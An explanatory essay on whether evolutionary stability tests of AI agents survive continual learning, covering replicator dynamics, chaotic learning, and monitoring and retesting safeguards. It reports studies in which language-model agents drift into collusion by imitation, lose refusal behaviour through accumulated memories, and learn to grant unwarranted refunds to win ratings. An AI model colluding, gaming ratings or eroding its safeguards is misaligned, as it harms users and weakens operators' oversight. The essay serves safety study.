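A patient owner may not be enough for fair-minded learning to survive if partners keep changing. The fair-minded learner takes losses early and gets its return later, once its partner has learned to cooperate. If that partner leaves after 20 steps and a new selfish learner replaces it, the fair-minded learner has to start teaching again. Long contracts between the same agents could therefore help fair-minded learning survive, while a market that rematches agents every day could favour selfish learning even if owners judged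 results only once a year.

Testing whether a learning rule resists invasion therefore requires choosing a horizon, and the choice can reverse the result. In the donation game, selfish learners would keep out fair-minded ones in a test of ten steps, but the opposite would happen in a test of 100. A vendor could measure invasion fitness at several horizons and give most weight to the one at which its customers decide whether to switch. A marketplace that ranks agents by last week's earnings may select for selfish learning, and could change which rule survives by ranking them over a longer period.

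## Does a test passed at release still hold once agents keep updating?

The ESS conditions assume that each policy stays fixed while selection changes how many agents use it. Biologists can often assume this because an animal's genes stay the same for its whole life. But many AI agents change much faster than selection acts on them. For example, an invader with a payoff lead of 0.27 takes about 17 units of time to grow from 1% of a population to half. If a unit is a month, a purchasing agent that revises its notes after each of three daily deals makes about 1,500 revisions in that time.

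The usual calculations assume a separation of timescales, in which agents play many games before any policy changes and the population settles after each newcomer before the next arrives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption. The calculations also work if agents learn much faster than owners copy policies, because a tester can then use the payoffs that agents earn after they finish learning. The hard case is when policies and their shares of the population change at similar speeds.

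### How updates change the result

A population that resists an invader at release may stop resisting it if the residents learn to accommodate it. In the donation game with no last round, an extortioner that demands twice its partner's payoff can't invade a tit-for-tat population, because its invasion fitness there is −2. If the residents learn to accept the smaller share, its invasion fitness rises to +0.29 and it can invade.

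Updating can also allow a policy that failed the test to resist invasion. If unconditional cooperators learn to stop cooperating with defectors, a defector's invasion fitness falls from +1 to nearly −2.

A vendor's update can change every copy of an agent at once. In the ten-round donation game, random drift might take years to raise the share of unconditional cooperators to 63%, above which defectors earn more than cooperators. But if a vendor with 70% of the market removes retaliation from its agents to prevent feuds, a defector averages 21.9 the next day, while cooperative agents earn 20.

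Identical copies may also keep making the same updates at the same time. In an example from Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, two agents need to choose different actions but start with the same expectations, so they keep switching together and always get the worst possible payoff.

A behaviour can spread without any agent being replaced, for example when agents read a shared log and copy something that worked once. An operator who tracked only which products people had installed would not detect the invading behaviour.

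Finally, updates create policies that nobody has tested. If each weekly update has a 2% chance of producing a version that some exploiter can invade, there is a 65% chance of at least one such version within a year. New competitors can also change the outcome. When Huynh and colleagues calculated which of five language models selection would favour, removing one could change the winner.

### When learning follows the replicator equation

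Some of the mathematics still applies when agents learn, because simple learning can resemble selection. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which a basic form of reinforcement learning, known as Cross learning, follows the replicator equation. The agent chooses actions at random, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If an action with probability x earns r, the agent raises that probability by θ(1 − x)r, where θ is the learning rate, and reduces the probability of every other action by a fraction θr.

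Suppose an agent chooses its first action 60% of the time, the first action earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.5, and θ is 0.1. Choosing the first action raises its probability to 63.2%, while choosing the second lowers it to 57%. The average result is 60.72%, an increase of 0.0072. In general, the average change is

θx(r − R),

where R is the agent's average payoff. This is the replicator equation, with the probabilities of one agent's actions in place of the shares of a population. An action that the agent seldom tries corresponds to a rare invader. The smaller the learning rate, the more closely a single agent's path follows this average.

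Exploration acts like mutation, so a learner that explores never quite eliminates a behaviour, harmful or useful. *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) adds a term θM(c − x) to Cross learning to pull each action's probability x towards a fixed level c with strength M. In the one-shot donation game, with M at 0.01 and c at one half, agents keep cooperating about 0.5% of the time instead of stopping altogether.

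Two agents that learn separately behave like two populations, which can change the outcome. In the hawk-dove game, a single population returns to half hawks and half doves. But Bauer and colleagues explain that plain replicator dynamics can't settle on a mixture of actions when each player has a separate population. If one learner plays hawk slightly more than half the time, the other gains by playing dove, which makes hawk even better for the first. Eventually one always plays hawk and takes the prize of 2, while the other always plays dove and gets nothing, even though playing hawk half the time passes the ESS test.

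Language-model training sometimes comes close to following the replicator equation. GRPO, a common training method, reinforces answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same question. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that GRPO produces a "replicator-type drift" when the rewards contain no errors. However, *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes the replicator equation as an idealisation of such training. Ordinary gradient ascent on the scores that a model converts into probabilities follows what *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls a "warped" version of the equation.

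With two actions and a payoff lead of Δ, the better action's share x grows at a rate of x(1 − x)Δ under the replicator equation and 2x²(1 − x)²Δ under the ordinary gradient. The better action gains in both cases, but with a lead of 1, it takes 4.6 units of time to go from 1% to half under the replicator equation and 54 under the ordinary gradient. Invasion fitness can therefore predict which behaviour training will reinforce but give a badly wrong estimate of how soon it will become common.

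### Cycles and chaos

The replicator equation also assumes very small steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compared three update rules that all approach the equation as their steps shrink. In a simple game with two actions, a rule based on biological reproduction always converged. Multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that raises an action's weight exponentially with its payoff, became unstable, and usually chaotic, when the steps were large enough.

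Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied this rule in a large population whose members would all benefit from avoiding congestion. Suppose that agents choose between two services, each of which becomes slower as more agents use it, and that the services are equally fast when 60% use the first. If all agents learn at the same rate a, the share x that uses the first service becomes

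x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − 0.6)))

in the next round. The population settles at 60% if a is below about 8.3. If a is 10, agents overreact to congestion, and the share ends up alternating between 89% and 31%.

The total delay is about 36% higher than it would be with a steady 60%, but the increase would not show on a dashboard of monthly averages, because the average share is still exactly 60%. Bielawski and colleagues prove that when the two choices have different cost curves, fast enough learning makes behaviour chaotic, even if agents learn at different rates.

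Learning can be chaotic even when agents update in tiny steps. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two learners playing a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie transfers a small payoff from one player to the other. When that payoff was 0.5, learning was chaotic from four of five starting points. In the most chaotic case, a small difference between two starting points grew tenfold about every 37 units of time, so measuring the agents' initial policies ten times as precisely would extend a forecast by only about 37 units.

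The learners' average payoffs were the same as in equilibrium, so payoffs alone wouldn't reveal the chaos. The problem may be worse in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions. The range of learning settings for which behaviour settles shrank towards zero as the number of players grew.

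When agents' policies cycle, a test result also depends on which version the vendor tests. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two agents that learn rock-paper-scissors by multiplicative weights. One plays rock 40% of the time at the start and 13.8% of the time after 2,000 steps, as both agents move further from the equilibrium of playing each move one third of the time. Their average behaviour over the whole run still approaches equilibrium. The latest version of an agent is therefore more exploitable than an agent that plays the average of all versions, and a vendor that releases the latest version releases the more exploitable one.

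### Learners that anticipate each other

Sato and colleagues point out that when a player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit it. They leave open what happens when both players can extrapolate, but conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or become too chaotic to predict.

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses each update partly for its effect on its partner's next update. Garrido-Merchán considers a game in which one agent chooses x and earns xy, while the other chooses y and earns −xy. Two ordinary learners with a step size of 0.1 spiral away from the equilibrium, and after 200 steps they are 2.7 times as far from it as when they started. If one of them takes the other's next update into account, the distance shrinks to about 37% of its starting value. Opponent shaping isn't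 guaranteed to have this effect in general, and an exploiter can use it to steer its partner towards unfavourable terms. A test against a frozen resident would miss this, because the steering works through the partner's updates.

### Drift and imitation in language-model agents

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Tipping Process* whether experience can undo trained behaviour. In their first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly, which deducted 0.2 from its reward, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The team trained versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool, by GRPO or by DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Before facing hard problems, each agent saw up to five easy ones, with its choices and rewards recorded in its prompt.

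| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after five easy problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The agents learned a sensible lesson but applied it too widely. The tool costs 0.5 more, so it is worth using on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points, while ten points are enough on a hard one. Nobody changed the model's weights during this drift, so a check that it was still the tested version would have passed. Han and colleagues note that the trained models were less accurate than the untrained one, but the difference for DPO (49.0% against 50.3%) is small enough to be luck. The percentages fit a test set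 of 157 problems, which would make the difference two problems.

The second experiment shows deviance spreading by imitation. Eight agents chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. All the agents could see the others' past choices and their results.

A population that never colludes would pass an invasion test here, because a lone colluder loses 20%. But the trained agents still colluded sometimes. When success required four colluders, the initial collusion rate was 76.8% without training, 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with the same probability, an agent does better by colluding once that probability passes a tipping point, which works like an invasion barrier.

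| Colluders needed | Probability above which colluding pays | What happened over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Collusion rose |
| 4 | 36% | Collusion rose |
| 6 | 64% | Collusion fell |
| 8 | 91% | Collusion fell |

GRPO had therefore brought the agents almost exactly to the tipping point for four colluders. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some said they colluded because they had seen the others succeed. The rates are rough because they appear to be based on 56 decisions by eight agents in seven scenarios.

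Training held up better in a third experiment, where two groups bargained over a number that one group wanted to raise and the other wanted to lower. Over six rounds, agents trained with DPO rarely acted against their assigned side, while untrained agents did so more often as the rounds went on. So feedback doesn't always erode training, even when agents see each other's choices.

### Memory, tools and workflows

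In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined agents that change by training themselves, accumulating memories, making tools or reorganising their workflow. After a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved the strategies it had learned, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to just 66.9%.

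Models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually, but a customer-service agent changed suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversations and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

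Reusing tools caused problems even without a competitor or attacker. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents made a tool for a harmless first task and could reuse it for a riskier second one. Averaged across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search improved a coding system by having it make three attempts and pick the best. The system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, including harmful ones.

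These experiments show that policies can change after release, but not that the new behaviours would invade a market, because the agents had no rivals and no owner copied the more successful ones. The memory experiments also include 40 cases whose histories the researchers wrote. Top models often acted against users' interests in those cases, which shows a weakness but not how often real experience would trigger it.

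### Agents that hardly respond to incentives

Huynh and colleagues found the opposite problem. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their total fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability. The group does best if each player contributes nothing when this probability is below one half and 20 units when it is above.

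Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lower their payoffs. Several models identified the better choice when asked separately but hardly changed their contributions.

They also failed to find the best response to partners that followed fixed rules. They played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best response was the usual equal share. With five partners that never contributed, Qwen3-235B still contributed about 30 of its 40 units, including 12 after success had become impossible. Free-riders could exploit such an agent, and it might never learn to stop contributing.

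The models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* largely failed to adapt to the size of the risk, but they did adapt to what other agents did. In games with partners that always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the models. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units when playing with copies of itself but only 10.5 alongside five generous Grok agents.

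That may also explain why Han and colleagues saw such rapid change. Their agents could read a record of which choices had earned rewards, whereas those in the contribution game had to work out the value of each choice themselves. An agent can ignore incentives in a new game and still imitate a rewarded example in its memory. Instructions can also have a large effect. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 units under a neutral prompt, but only 0.3 under a prompt stating that only its own final payoff mattered. Even if a policy barely reacted to the stakes in a test, a vendor can't assume it will survive a prompt update.

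### What could replace a one-time test?

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting after each update | Resistance to the listed invaders, within the test's error rate, until the next update | Many games, and no learning between tests |
| Monitoring behaviour | Nothing in advance, but a chance to respond early | Access to interactions, and regular probes |
| Limiting each update | A known limit on how much a tested lead can shrink | Slower improvement and slower defence |
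| A bound on regret | Average payoff close to that of the best fixed action | Possible loss of cooperation |
| A bound on exploitation | A limit on what any partner can take or gain | Missed opportunities, and sometimes harm to bystanders |

Retesting suits agents that their vendor updates occasionally and keeps fixed in between. A test against 100 invaders, with 130 games per pairing, takes about 13,000 games. Repeating it every night would take 4.8 million games a year. If each weekly update has a 2% chance of being open to invasion, a test that catches 90% of vulnerable updates cuts the chance of releasing at least one in a year from 65% to about 10%. Retesting is much less practical when each customer's agent keeps its own memory, since every agent is then a different resident. Releasing lessons from experience in monthly batches would reduce the number of tests, but a useful improvement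 might have to wait up to a month.

Monitoring can catch changes between tests if it measures behaviour instead of counting installed products. A random sample of 299 interactions has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them. If nobody defects in the sample, it can't show whether agents would still retaliate, so an operator also needs to send in simulated defectors. The operator must also respond quickly, since collusion in Han and colleagues' example spread from five agents to all eight in two rounds.

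Limiting updates gives a more exact guarantee. If payoffs in a one-shot game lie between 0 and 1 and an update changes at most a share δ of an agent's choices, an invader's payoff from residents can rise by at most δ. The residents' payoff from each other can fall by at most 2δ, because both sides have changed. The residents' lead over the invader therefore shrinks by at most 3δ, so a lead of 0.3 lasts if fewer than 10% of choices have changed.

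The vendor has to measure how much the agent has changed since the last tested version, because ten updates of 1% could use up the whole margin. Small changes also compound over longer tasks. If each of 50 steps independently has a 1% chance of differing, about 39% of complete tasks will contain a difference. The limit on change has to cover memory and tools as well as weights, and a strict limit slows the agent's response to a new exploiter.

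### Guarantees against any opponent

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action against the same moves by its partners. With payoffs between 0 and 1, n actions and T rounds, multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate keeps expected regret below

√(T ln(n)/2),

whatever the partners do. With ten actions, that is about 0.11 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The agent needs to know what every action would have earned, which a purchasing agent seldom does. As Bielawski and colleagues note, keeping regret low indefinitely also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, so the agent reacts more and more slowly.

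Low regret may be the wrong goal for cooperation. In the donation game, given the partner's moves, defecting would have earned 1 more than cooperating in every round. An agent can therefore have low regret only if it almost always defects, even when this leads its partner to stop cooperating. Two such agents earn about 0 each per round, instead of the 2 each they would earn by cooperating.

Limiting how much an agent can be exploited can preserve cooperation. Whatever its partner does, a tit-for-tat agent that makes no mistakes never has a total payoff below −1, because the partner must cooperate once before it can exploit the agent again. In a game with no last round, the two agents' average payoffs are equal and can't add up to more than 4, so no partner can average more than the 2 that residents earn from each other. This holds even if the partner learns or predicts its opponent's moves,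 as long as the tit-for-tat agent doesn't change.

An invader could behave like a resident, so no policy can lower that limit below what residents earn from each other, and neutral invaders remain possible. The guarantee also weakens when agents make mistakes, and a 1% error rate halves what tit-for-tat agents earn together. A safe policy may also gain little. For example, Sato and colleagues point out that the equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors can't beat anybody. In large groups, limiting an exploiter's gain can hurt bystanders, as when everyone stops contributing to punish one free-rider.

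An agent may need to keep several quantities within limits at once, such as its own losses and the harm to customers. Garrido-Merchán describes a theorem by David Blackwell that applies when the acceptable combinations of average results form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. The agent can force its long-run averages into that set if, for every straight boundary with the whole set on one side, it can choose its actions so that its expected result stays on that side whatever its opponent does. If the limits conflict too much, this condition fails, so a vendor can find out before release that no learning rule could guarantee them all.
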